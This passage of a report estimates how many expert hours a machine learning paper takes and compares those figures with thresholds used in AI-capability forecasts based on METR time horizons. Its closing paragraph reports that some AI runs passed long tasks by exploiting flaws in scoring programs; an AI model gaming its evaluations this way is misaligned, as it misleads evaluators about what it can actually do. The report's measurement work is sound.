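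|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Hours worked by 43 researchers | Experiments and a short paper on an assigned idea | Below the main-conference bar on average | 103 |
| Pankratz | Personal log, outside machine learning | One doctoral project, including false starts | Thesis chapter | 661 |
| Schiffels | Personal log, outside machine learning | Final edits, coordination and submission | Submitted paper | Over 90 |
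| *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* | Approximate log, with AI doing much of the work | Problem, data, software and evaluation | Pilot study | About 80 |
| Rascoussier | Personal tally, with AI doing much of the work | Routing software and a first report | Public software release and technical report | Over 100 |
| Kim and colleagues | Estimates by 15 experts | Literature review to finished paper, using existing data | No fixed standard | About 296 (range 40 to 720) |
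| Beel and colleagues | Their own estimate | A small study and paper | Likely rejection at reputable conferences | 10 to 40 |
| Starace and colleagues | Timesheets, including unattended runs | Replicating a published paper's experiments | 41.4% of the weighted requirements | 48 |
| Kwa and colleagues, on RE-Bench | Fixed time limit | One research-engineering problem | Best score achieved in the time | 8 |

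## What lab practice and publication rates imply

Few researchers log their hours, but many laboratories and training programmes publish how many people they had, for how long, and how many papers they produced. Dividing the total time by the number of papers gives a rough estimate of the hours per paper. Most results fall between 1,000 and 2,000 hours, ten to twenty times the 103-hour average in the Stanford study. Some of that gap is time spent on things other than the paper, and some is a real difference in how long the work took.

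### Dividing time by papers

The calculation is short:

researcher-months per paper = people × months × share of time spent on research ÷ papers produced

A researcher-month is one work-month, or about 167 hours. Four people who work full time for three months and produce one paper spend 12 researcher-months on it, or about 2,000 hours. If they spend only three quarters of their time on research, the total is 9 researcher-months, or about 1,500 hours.

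A doctoral student who writes five first-author papers in five years spends an average of at most 12 months on each. The true figure must be lower, because a doctorate also includes courses, teaching and help with other people's papers. If those take half the student's time, each paper takes six months, or 1,000 hours. Including two co-authors who each worked on the paper for a month would raise the total to eight months.

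The number of people and months is often public, but the share of time spent on research almost never is, so it is easy to assume people spent all their time on it. Paper counts can also mislead, because some programmes report how many participants published instead of how many papers they wrote. If ten people write five papers in pairs, all ten have published, but they have produced only half a paper per person.

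### Fixed-length research programmes

Programmes that train people in AI safety research suit this method well, because everyone works full time for a known number of weeks and aims to finish with a paper. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants in teams of three or four for 13 weeks. They spend the first week comparing possible projects and the other 12 on the research and the paper. At 40 hours a week each, a paper takes a team of three 1,560 person-hours and a team of four 2,080.

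The papers usually meet at least the standard for workshop acceptance. According to LASR Labs, NeurIPS workshops accepted all five of its 2024 papers, and four of the five groups in 2023 had papers accepted at workshops or at ICLR. In a recruiting message for the programme, Nawab (2026) reports a 50% NeurIPS acceptance rate for the spring 2025 cohort, about twice the rate for all submissions that year.

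A team of three and a team of four each get 13 weeks and write one paper. The fourth person adds 520 hours to the formula's result, whether or not they improve the paper. The formula therefore measures the labour the programme supplied, which may be more than the project needed.

MATS, a larger fellowship, matches each participant with a mentor. One mentor, Neel Nanda, runs Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he describes a 12-week phase in which participants work in pairs, with a weekly 90-minute check-in. At 40 hours a week each, a pair works 960 hours in total. All of his recent participants had published the resulting paper at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

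That is about half the LASR figure, even though the publication bar is higher, but it leaves out work done before and after. Participants earn their places partly through a two-week sprint in pairs, which takes another 160 hours. Afterwards they often stay for 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and sometimes to write a second. A pair that spends three extra months on the same paper works about 2,100 hours in total.

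The extra months seem to matter. MATS surveyed participants who stayed for a four-month extension after its ten-week programme in early 2024. They generally felt that the ten weeks had only given them some momentum and that they were still far from publishable results. About 75% later published their work in some form, such as a blog post or code, and about 57% published a peer-reviewed paper. Each participant had roughly 1,070 working hours across the two phases, which works out to about 1,870 hours for every person who published a peer-reviewed paper. The percentages are uncertain because the two surveys had only 16 and 18 responses from a group of 36.

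The AI company Anthropic originally planned its Fellows Program as six months of full-time work, with each fellow producing a paper as first or joint first author. The programme now lasts four months, and Anthropic reports that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* traces the 80% to the first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows, who had six months, so the figure applies to the original length. That gives about 1,250 hours per published fellow, compared with about 830 if the four-month length were used.

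| Programme | Time supplied | Output | Hours per paper or published participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 3 or 4 people for 13 weeks | One paper | 1,560 to 2,080 |
| Nanda's MATS group, main phase only | 2 people for 12 weeks | One paper | 960 |
| Nanda's MATS group, with the sprint and three extra months | 2 people for about 6 months | One paper | About 2,100 |
| MATS, early 2024, with the extension | 1 person for about 6 months | Peer-reviewed paper for 57% | About 1,870 |
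| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | 1 person for 6 months | Paper for over 80% | About 1,250 |

All these figures assume that participants spent their whole working week on research. The last two would be higher per paper if participants wrote papers together.

Longer publication records don't fix the problem. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks papers by former participants. Of the 33 whose last stage was the extension of the sixth cohort, 31 had published, with a median of three papers each. Those participants had about two years to publish, and many of the papers may come from later jobs, so dividing the programme's length by three could greatly understate the time a paper takes. In the ninth cohort, only 12 of 87 people had published anything after about six months.

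### What the programmes leave out

Programme organisers favour projects that fit the time available. Anthropic's fellows mostly use public models and tools, which rules out much of the work that depends on a company's own systems. A question that needs a year of work is a poor choice for a 13-week course, and a team that gets its main result early can fill the remaining weeks with more experiments. Project selection and fixed programme lengths therefore help explain why so many of these projects take about three months.

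MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for around 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort, so its participants are probably more able than most beginners. But many participants in these programmes are still beginners. LASR has taken undergraduates, as well as chemists and physicists who had never worked on AI safety, and they must spend part of their 13 weeks learning things that an experienced researcher already knows.

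Counting the mentors' time would barely change the total hours. Nanda's check-ins add up to 18 hours over 12 weeks, about 2% of the pair's time, and MATS says its mentors often have only one or two hours a week for technical discussion. But Nanda helps participants choose a problem, design clean experiments and recognise a dead end, and describes these as skills that take very long to learn and very little time to use. Without a mentor, the same pair might need far more than 18 extra hours.

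AI tools lower the figures. In the September 2025 guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda recalls that MATS participants became much better within six months and credits a good part of the change to better language models. The hours in recent programmes, like the logs of AI-assisted projects, therefore understate how long the work takes without AI.

### Doctoral students and professors

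No one seems to have counted first-author papers for a representative group of machine learning doctoral students. The nearest substitute is *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025), which covers 57 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who gave job talks at leading computer science departments in 2024 and 2025. It measures their output in points, where one point is the average effort behind a paper at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS.

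The candidates in AI, who were competing for professorships, averaged 5.3 points from first-author papers. Over a five-year doctorate, that is about 11 months, or 1,900 hours, per point, though some candidates also had several years of research after their doctorates. An ordinary student publishes less, so the same calculation would give more months per paper, but that wouldn't mean the student's papers were harder to write.

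The 11 months also include time the AI candidates spent on other people's papers. Counting everything they had co-authored, they averaged 16.2 points. Luo also splits each paper's points equally among its authors, which gives 3.35 points per candidate. Sixty months divided by 3.35 is about 18 researcher-months per point, or 3,000 hours, for all the authors combined. An equal split is crude because a first author usually does much more than the others. The 3,000 hours also include all the time the candidates spent on courses and teaching.

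Luo's main purpose is to compare fields. From 2019 to 2023, the equivalent of 1,717 professors worked in machine learning, and the three main conferences published 22,851 papers. That comes to about 4.5 months of a professor's time per paper. This figure is a poor measure of how long a project takes, because the count of people omits students and company researchers, who do much of the work.

The same calculation for other fields suggests that machine learning papers take fairly little of a professor's time. An operating systems paper takes 4.3 times as much as a machine learning paper and a computer networks paper 3.6 times as much, while a natural language processing paper takes about the same. The true differences may be smaller, because the calculation includes papers from company laboratories but not the staff who work there, and companies publish a great deal of machine learning.

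### Surveys of authors

No survey appears to have asked a large group of machine learning authors how long their papers took. The closest is in computer systems, the field that covers hardware, networks, operating systems and databases. Frachtenberg and Koster (2020), in *A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences*, heard from 918 authors of papers at 56 conferences in 2017. One question was how many months the paper took to research and write. Leaving out papers with no answer, the responses were:

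| Months to research and write | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7% |
| 4 to 6 | 26% |
| 7 to 9 | 19% |
| 10 to 12 | 21% |
| 13 or more | 27% |

The median paper took seven to nine calendar months. The question did not cover how many people worked on the paper or how much of their week it took. An eight-month project could take four work-months if one person worked on it half time, or 32 if four people worked on it full time. Frachtenberg and Koster found no significant link between how long a paper took and how many authors it had.

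The answers also depend on memory, and some authors had trouble recalling the details by the time the survey went out in the summer of 2018. Co-authors disagreed more about a paper's duration than about anything else, though usually by no more than three months. About 42% of the papers had been rejected at least once, and those with more rejections tended to have longer reported durations, so some authors may have counted months of waiting for reviews. The survey did not include papers that were never published.

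Machine learning is probably quicker. A systems researcher writing in Communications of the ACM guessed that a really good new idea in reinforcement learning might take six months to publish if accepted at the first attempt. Scaling down the systems survey's times by Luo's ratios would give two or three months for a typical machine learning paper. This estimate is weak because the ratios compare professors' effort and the survey measures calendar time, but it does match how some machine learning researchers plan their work.

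### Short sprints and longer papers

Nanda's guide recommends much shorter projects for beginners. It suggests spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then moving on to sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the default is to drop the project unless it looks truly promising. Nanda also says that newcomers in the MATS group can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. The sprints are meant to find a project worth spending those months on.

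Established teams do something similar. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a limit of about two weeks on open-ended exploration, on the grounds that most research directions lead nowhere.

If a researcher searching for an idea drops three two-week sprints for every one that grows into a paper, the dropped sprints take 240 hours, more than twice the Stanford average for a whole project. The formula includes those hours, which a time log that starts with the surviving idea would miss, even when the researcher spent them on unrelated questions that belong to separate, abandoned projects.

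Much of a surviving project is also exploration. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what to do about it. Preparing the write-up then adds more research. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recommends checking at least three quarters of the experiments before writing, if possible by reimplementing them in a different way. Once the main claims are clear, new experiments that test them more decisively can be worthwhile.

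Interpretability suits short projects because, as Nanda notes, it needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. Nanda's participants produce a paper in a few months, but researchers who train large models from scratch may need longer.

### The effect of deadlines

Conference deadlines partly determine how long a project lasts. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has helped run NeurIPS and ICLR, describes their effect on his group in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*. The group publishes at the main machine learning conferences and at those for computer vision and language, so it has a deadline roughly every two months. He says students sometimes come two months before a deadline to ask for an idea they could finish in time.

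Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. In these cases the student chooses a question to fit those hours, so the project's length is weak evidence of how long good research takes. Bengio thinks the rush produces incremental papers with too little checking, and that some of the most important advances came from slower work. He also estimates that students now finish a doctorate with at least 50% more papers than they did 20 or 30 years ago. If the doctorate takes the same time, the formula gives at least a third fewer hours per paper, even though researchers may just be dividing their work into smaller papers.

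Some researchers, such as those in computer vision, still have a conference deadline roughly every two months, except over the summer. In a list kept by the University of Tübingen, the 2026 deadlines include ECCV on 5 March, the NeurIPS datasets track on 7 May, ICLR on 25 September and CVPR on 16 November. The gaps between these are about nine, 20 and seven weeks.

A deadline can also lead researchers to do a lot of work in a short period. Irpan (2016), in *Right Questions*, describes having just over a month to get from an idea to an ICLR submission, with the next big deadline three months later. Irpan judged from past experience that the odds of getting results in a month were low, and worked long hours through October to have a chance. Five weeks at 60 hours a week would be 300 hours, nearly two ordinary work-months. Estimates that assume a 40-hour week will be too low for such periods.

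Rejection, on the other hand, lengthens projects. Rieck's *If At First You Don't Succeed…* lists the submission history of each paper from one machine learning research group. Most were accepted at the first attempt, but a paper on generating molecules failed to get into NeurIPS 2023, ICLR 2024, ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2024 before ICLR 2025 accepted it. This added more than a year to the project's calendar time. It may have added much less working time, depending on how many experiments the authors added between attempts.

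### Why this method gives more hours than time logs

A time log includes only the hours that someone assigned to a project, while the formula includes everything the person was doing at the time. Dividing the 4,042 hours in Pankratz's doctoral log by its four research projects gives about 1,010 hours per project, about 50% more than the 661 hours logged for one of them. Courses and teaching account for some of the difference, though the other projects may also have been longer. Someone without the log who assumed three full-time years of 2,000 hours each would have estimated 1,500 hours per project.

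The same correction applies to the training programmes. LASR offers guest talks and networking events, and participants in the MATS extension spent part of it planning their careers. If a LASR team of four spent a fifth of its time on such activities and another fifth learning what an experienced researcher would already know, its 2,080 hours would fall to about 1,250, still 12 times the Stanford average. Most of the remaining difference is probably because the LASR projects are larger than the Stanford ones.

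Failure accounts for another part of the gap. The 1,870 hours for MATS include the time of the 43% of participants who did not publish a peer-reviewed paper. Each participant who did publish one had about 1,070 hours, which is the better figure for the length of a successful project if they had no co-authors. Some of the 43% may also have completed good research that no conference accepted.

The length of the programmes limits how much serial work a project can contain, and serial work is what a time horizon measures. A LASR project lasts 13 weeks, or 520 working hours, so unless people work overtime, no chain of steps in it can take longer than that, however many people are on the team. A forecaster who uses the full 2,080 hours for a team of four treats parallel work as one long task. This fourfold difference delays the forecast by 8 to 14 months, depending on the doubling time.

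## How widely projects vary and what a single figure hides

The longest machine learning projects take a hundred times as many hours as the shortest, so a forecast depends heavily on which project N describes. Some of the variation comes from the kind of research and some from the people doing it. A few very long projects take up a large share of all research time, which raises the average project length above the typical length.

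### Kinds of project

Prompting studies are among the shortest projects because they don't involve training a model. Si and colleagues recorded an average of 103 hours for studies of this kind, but the people who proposed the ideas had also kept them small enough to carry out within three months.

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and the time it takes to build depends mostly on how many tasks it has and how carefully people check them. Eight annotators spent about 60 hours making the tasks for *360CityArena* (2026), which tests whether AI can find its way around a virtual Tokyo neighbourhood. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts spent 346 hours working out what went wrong in 289 runs by groups of AI agents. The 130 web-search tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) took at least 1,000 hours, and the 300 computer-use tasks in *OS-Omni*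 (2026) took 2,800. The 67,264 labels in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) took more than 5,000 hours. These totals cover making and checking the tasks or labels, but not running the experiments or writing the paper.

Much of this work happens in parallel. Thirty graduate students built the OS-Omni benchmark, averaging about 93 hours each, or about 2,800 hours in total, and a single task took about nine hours. Since METR does not count a collection of short jobs as a long task, a 2,800-hour benchmark could be easier for an AI than a 500-hour study in which each experiment depends on the last.

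Interpretability papers are more like that 500-hour study, because what researchers find inside a model determines what they look for next. Each of Nanda's pairs has 960 hours for a paper in the main phase of the programme, or 480 hours per person.

No one seems to have published how many expert hours go into a new training method tested at several scales. Researchers usually develop such a method on small models and then have to show that it still helps on larger ones. Comparing four methods on three sizes of model, with five settings for each combination, takes 60 training runs, and a fourth size adds 20 more. Diagnosing the runs that fail takes expert time. One of METR's eight-hour problems, described by Kwa and colleagues, is a small piece of this kind of research. The solver has to predict the best combination of model width and training steps for a fairly large run, using only runs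 less than a fiftieth of that size.

Data on how many hours theoretical results take are also missing. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) provides the nearest evidence. It analyses how long Raff took to reproduce published machine learning papers by writing new code. Raff reproduced theory-heavy papers at 0.73 times the baseline rate, mainly experimental papers at 0.86 times, and papers that balanced the two at 1.57 times. The difference between theory and experiment is well within the margin of error. Programming a published algorithm is also very different from proving something new about it, and a proof may take an afternoon or never succeed.

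Pretraining a large model (training it from scratch on a vast amount of data) takes far more work than any of these. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that GPT-4 took "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort", though the remark may have been about the later GPT-4.5. If 200 people worked for a year, they would put in 400,000 hours. An effort like this contains many research projects, so it makes little sense to count it as a single project.

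### Variation between people

The same work can take far fewer people the second time. Alex Paino, who led the machine learning side of pretraining for GPT-4.5, told Altman that rebuilding GPT-4 would now probably take five to ten people. According to Windows Central, Paino said OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a model of similar ability, using much of what it had developed for its newer systems.

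Timing many people on the same task shows how much the hours depend on the person. *Echoes of AI* (2025) did this with 72 software developers. Most finished within five hours, and the slowest took 13. That developer knew Java well but had not used it for several versions, and spent another 12 to 16 hours studying the tools before starting. Including the study time would roughly double the total.

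Raff's data cover the opposite case, one person working on many papers. For the 90 papers with known start and end dates, the median time was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8. The longest attempt in Raff's earlier study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), took four and a half years, on and off. Differences in skill between people cannot explain this spread, but interruptions explain some of it, because Raff often put papers aside. The effects of person and project are also hard to separate completely, since, as Raff notes, someone with a different background might have found different papers difficult.

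Familiarity with the code accounts for some of the variation between people. Borg, Tornhill and Mones studied development times in 40 companies' codebases in *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023). In low-quality code, developers who had written little of a file needed 45% more time for small changes and 93% more for large ones. These effects are much smaller than the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and maintainers. The developers in the 2023 study probably already knew their company's tools, whereas Kwa and colleagues report that contractors often had to learn what a tool was before they could use it.

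Familiarity with the topic may also affect how long a project takes. In the Stanford study, the people assigned AI ideas took 19 fewer hours on average than the others and rated their familiarity higher, at 3.4 out of 5 compared with 2.9. This could easily be a coincidence.

People also disagree about how long the same work would take. For example, Kim and colleagues collected estimates of 5 to 90 days for similar biomedical research. This variation between people doesn't make a project harder for an AI.

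### Why the mean exceeds the median

Many delays grow with the size of a project instead of adding a few days here and there. A bug that forces a team to repeat every experiment adds ten times as much work to a project with ten times as many experiments. Project lengths are therefore spread less evenly around the average than they would be if each delay added only a few days.

*AgentHorizon* (2026), another computer-use benchmark, took about 6,080 hours of human work, though its creators had expected 1,960. They attribute the overrun to extra rounds of review, one of which took 1.2 hours for each of 850 recordings, or 1,020 hours in total. But recording and annotating the tasks took 3,400 hours, which already exceeded the estimate for the whole project, so the reviews were probably not the only reason.

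A simple model of a project's length is:

T = B × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

T is the final length, B is the length if everything goes to plan, and each f is something that lengthens or shortens the work. A complication that adds 50% has an f of 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log T = log B + log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log fₙ

The sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. If log T is normal, T has a lognormal distribution, and a project is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it.

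The doubled projects add more hours than the halved ones save, which pulls the mean above the median. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, gives the example of a one-week job that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, but the mean is about 1.17 weeks. For a lognormal distribution with median m:

mean = m × e^(s²/2)

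Here s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the hours. When s is 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median. When s is 1, it is 65% above, and when s is 2, it is more than seven times the median.

Several kinds of work roughly follow this pattern. Kwa and colleagues found that people's times on a single task were roughly lognormal, and *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) reports the same for construction delays. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of scientific software, reports that problems took a median of 28 days to close and a mean of 131. Slides on effort estimation from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, describe software effort as nearly always right-skewed.

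The value of s for machine learning projects is much less certain. *Task estimation*, an analysis of software development times, found a lognormal distribution with an s of 1, but that describes how far tasks ran over or under their estimates. Task lengths would probably vary more, because some tasks are bigger to begin with. Raff's mean and median imply an s of about 1.7, which is probably too high for working hours because Raff's times include interruptions.

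A lognormal distribution can also underpredict very large overruns, as it did for a set of software projects that Bernhardsson analysed. The median project in that set took exactly as long as estimated, while the average project took 1.81 times as long.

The Stanford projects do not show a long tail, since their mean is below their median. This is weak evidence against the model, because the ideas had to fit into three months and the hours of people who left the study are missing. A representative sample of machine learning projects might look different, but nobody seems to have collected one.

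### A worked example

Suppose the median project takes 500 hours and s is 1, round numbers chosen to be roughly consistent with the evidence. The mean is then about 820 hours, and the middle 80% of projects take between about 140 and 1,800 hours.

The share of projects shorter than x hours, and the share of all research hours that go into those projects, are:

share of projects = Φ(z)

share of hours = Φ(z − s), where z = ln(x / m) / s

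Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The results for several lengths are:

| Length | Projects shorter than this | Research hours spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one work-month) | 14% | 2% |
| 500 hours | 50% | 16% |
| 1,000 hours | 76% | 38% |
| 1,360 hours | 84% | 50% |
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | 92% | 65% |
| 3,150 hours | 97% | 80% |

Long projects are rare, but one work-year project takes as much time as 12 work-month projects. An AI that could do every project under 1,000 hours could do about three quarters of all projects, yet people currently spend more than 60% of their research time on the longer ones.

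The difference between mean and median also matters for the estimates from laboratories and training programmes, because dividing total time by the number of papers gives a mean. Luo's data on job candidates, for example, imply a mean of about 1,900 hours per first-author paper. If s is 1, the median would be about 1,150 hours. The gap should be smaller for fixed-length programmes such as LASR Labs, where every team has about the same amount of time.

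The mean is more useful than the median for planning because, as Bernhardsson points out, means, unlike medians, add up across projects. If a laboratory budgets the median of 500 hours for each of ten projects, its total will be 5,000 hours, but it should expect to need about 8,200.

### What "the length of a project" can mean

A forecaster who wants to know when an AI could first produce a paper on its own might use the length of the shortest publishable project. A lognormal distribution has no minimum, so the example uses the length that 10% of projects fall below. Another choice is the median, which puts half of all projects within reach. A forecaster who cares about how much research labour AI could replace needs a threshold high enough that the projects below it account for most of the hours worked. In the example, that threshold is at least 1,360 hours.

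| Meaning | Hours | Delay if horizons double every seven months | Delay if they double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest publishable project | 140 | None | None |
| Median project | 500 | 13 months | 7 months |
| Length that covers half of research hours | 1,360 | 23 months | 13 months |

Two forecasters could therefore agree on how long research projects take and how fast AI is improving, and still give dates almost two years apart.

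The lengths also change if the assumed median or spread is wrong:

| Median | s | Shortest publishable project | Mean | Length that covers half of research hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 70 | 410 | 680 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 260 | 570 | 640 |
| 500 | 1 | 140 | 820 | 1,360 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 70 | 1,540 | 4,740 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 280 | 1,650 | 2,720 |

Doubling the median doubles every length, which delays each date by one doubling time, or four to seven months. Changing the spread, s, leaves the median alone but can change the other lengths more. Raising s from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the shortest publishable project about a quarter as long, which brings its date forward by 7 to 13 months. It also makes the length that covers half of research hours more than seven times as long, which delays that date by 12 to 20 months.

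Some of the spread in real timesheets would come from differences between people, which a forecaster should remove. If variation between people and variation between projects are independent, their squared log standard deviations add. With a total s of 1 and an s of 0.5 for people, the s for projects is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. Removing the variation between people lowers the length that covers half of research hours from 1,360 hours to about 1,060, which moves the date by less than three months. Unless people vary much more than this, mistakes about the size of the largest projects matter more.

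## The project sizes that forecasts treat as decisive

Forecasters have picked project lengths from one work-week to ten work-years as turning points for AI research, a 500-fold range. Most are for coding projects, and none of the forecasters derived theirs from how long a research paper takes to produce.

### One work-week and one work-month

The shortest project lengths come from people at METR and mark an early stage of automation. Rein's heuristic was that concern should rise at 40 hours, and Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation at tens of hours.

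In its 2025 paper, METR extrapolated the trend further, to a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, at a 50% success rate. It chose one month because of how soon new employees become productive and what Ngo expected of a one-month AGI. Both reasons concern what a capable worker can do in a month, and neither helps a forecaster judge how much of AI research a system with a one-month horizon could take over.

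### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provides the timing behind the AI 2027 scenario, with additional forecasts from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. It forecasts when a leading AI company will develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers. Coding includes implementing an experiment, but not thinking of it or deciding whether it is worth running.

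Both forecasters required an 80% success rate, but on tasks of different lengths. Jurkovic chose 1.5 work-months (240 hours, counting a work-month as 160 hours), and Lifland chose ten work-years (20,000 hours).

Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, thought that an AI with a one-month time horizon could already automate large parts of AI research and development with a little input from colleagues. Jurkovic also argued that METR's human contractors would themselves have a time horizon of only about 90 minutes on METR's tasks, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before it could handle very long ones.

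The comparison with contractors is weak evidence. Contractors often failed because they got bored or moved on to better-paid tasks, which matters less for engineers with permanent jobs. GPT-5 also passed the 90-minute threshold in 2025 without replacing AI companies' engineers.

Lifland's ten-year figure began as six months of real coding work, measured by how long the best engineers would take with strong incentives. Lifland judged that an AI that could fairly consistently do six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that anything under a week was highly unlikely to be enough. Because METR's trend describes performance on METR's own tasks, Lifland then converted the six months of real work into an equivalent length on those tasks.

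The conversion multiplied the length by 20, for two main reasons:

- **Easier tasks.** Real work has difficulties that METR's tasks leave out. Lifland thought poor feedback was probably the most important, since an engineer often cannot run a program to find out whether the work is good.
- **Slower people.** METR's contractors are competent, but they are not the best engineers, are not always experts in the task, and do not know the code in advance. A job that takes a company's best engineer six months would take them longer.

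Lifland's factor of 20 could combine a factor of four for slower people and a factor of five for easier tasks, though Lifland did not split it up. Lifland also gave reasons for a smaller adjustment. Familiarity with the code matters less on a long project, because there is time to learn it, and some of METR's scoring is harsher than real life. The factor of 20 is a judgment, and Lifland's 80% range for the final length runs from one month to 1,200 years. Horizons would take about five years to grow from one end of that range to the other if they double every 131 days, which is METR's estimate for recent models. Jurkovic's range is narrower, from 16 to 4,000 hours.

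The 80% success rate is also a compromise. Lifland argued that an AI with skills as even as a good engineer's could qualify as a superhuman coder with a rate somewhat below 50%, because METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded. The AIs of 2025 had much more uneven skills and might have needed over 90%. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to fall in between, and 80% was convenient because METR already published 80% horizons.

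Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median date of 2027 from this method in April 2025, although their project lengths differ by a factor of 83. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. At a constant rate, AI would reach Jurkovic's length after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. But each gave a probability of at least 40% to a trend in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that trend, AI would reach the two lengths after 29 and 37 months, which reduces the gap from 28 months to eight. Their simulation also let AI speed up AI research, which brought both dates forward.

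Lifland gave more weight to a second method, which replaces the large conversion with several smaller steps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on five of METR's seven RE-Bench problems. Jurkovic expected AI to need 16 more months of progress after that, and Lifland 18, to handle coding projects of roughly two to four weeks with clear instructions and automatic tests. The forecasters then estimated how long AI would take to gain each further ability, such as handling codebases of 500,000 lines or working from a vague description without tests. They guessed that the horizon would have grown to about six months by the end of these steps. Each step is still a guess, but estimating them separately shows where the forecasters disagree. For working without tests, Jurkovic allowed three months of progress, Lifland six, and the FutureSearch forecasters 18.

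### The automated coder

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend and guess what horizon an automated coder would need. They then convert that horizon into "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so that forecast progress can slow down if chips run short or speed up as AI helps with the research. The model covers research taste in a separate stage.

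Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his guess for the required 80% horizon from three work-years to one in April. The only reason they give is that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. That model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so Kokotajlo was using it to judge what an AI that could handle year-long tasks could do. His judgment may be right, but other people can't check it.

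Shortening the project length from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's current assumed doubling time of four months. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved roughly a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the shorter length explains perhaps a third of the change. Kokotajlo also reduced the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months, and the group added data from new models.

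METR found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, Kokotajlo's requirement of an 80% horizon of one work-year corresponds to a 50% horizon of four to six work-years. An AI with a 50% horizon of one work-year would have an 80% horizon of only two or three months.

### Coding projects and research papers

| Forecaster | Length in hours | Success rate | Kind of work | Reason given |
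|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein | 40 | Not specified | Work that a company might hand to AI | Companies could plausibly delegate weeks' worth of work |
| METR, 2025 | 167 | 50% | Mainly software tasks | New employees become productive after about a month; Ngo's one-month AGI |
| Jurkovic, 2025 | 240 | 80% | Coding, on METR's tasks | AI could do much of AI research with a little help |
| Lifland, 2025 | About 1,000 | 80% | Real coding work | AI could automate large coding projects |
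| Lifland, 2025 | 20,000 | 80% | Coding, on METR's tasks | The same ability, adjusted for easier tasks and slower people |
| Kokotajlo, until April 2026 | 6,000 | 80% | Coding, on METR's tasks | A guess at what replacing all coders requires |
| Kokotajlo, from April 2026 | 2,000 | 80% | Coding, on METR's tasks | Opus 4.6 was impressive |

Lifland's 1,000 hours of real work is close, by coincidence, to the 960 hours that one of Nanda's pairs spends on an interpretability paper. Lifland's figure is for a large coding project at an AI company, while the pair spends much of its time working out what to investigate and what the results mean.

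A paper also takes much less coding than its total hours suggest. In the invented project on uncertain answers, the student spent 110 hours writing code for the final method, about a ninth of the work in a 1,000-hour coding project. An AI could therefore write the code for most papers well before it could replace a company's engineers. Even an AI that could replace the engineers could still be poor at choosing what to study.

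A forecaster interested in research papers should use the time a paper takes a human expert, N, instead of a figure from this table. If N is 500 hours, using Kokotajlo's 2,000 hours adds two doublings to the forecast, or almost nine months at 131 days per doubling. Using Kokotajlo's threshold also changes the required success rate for a forecaster who had 50% in mind.

### The latest measurements

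In May 2026, METR published a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March. METR could not give a more exact figure because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. A March note on how modelling choices affect METR's results (METR, 2026) reports that no task was longer than 30 hours, so any horizon of a work-month or more was an extrapolation well beyond the tasks.

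Metavert also summarises METR's report on the risks from frontier AI, which covers February and March 2026:

| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models | About 12 hours (range 5 to 61) | About 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| Companies' best internal models | Probably 16 hours or more | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. An AI can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and a long horizon that relies on such passes overstates how much useful work the AI can do.

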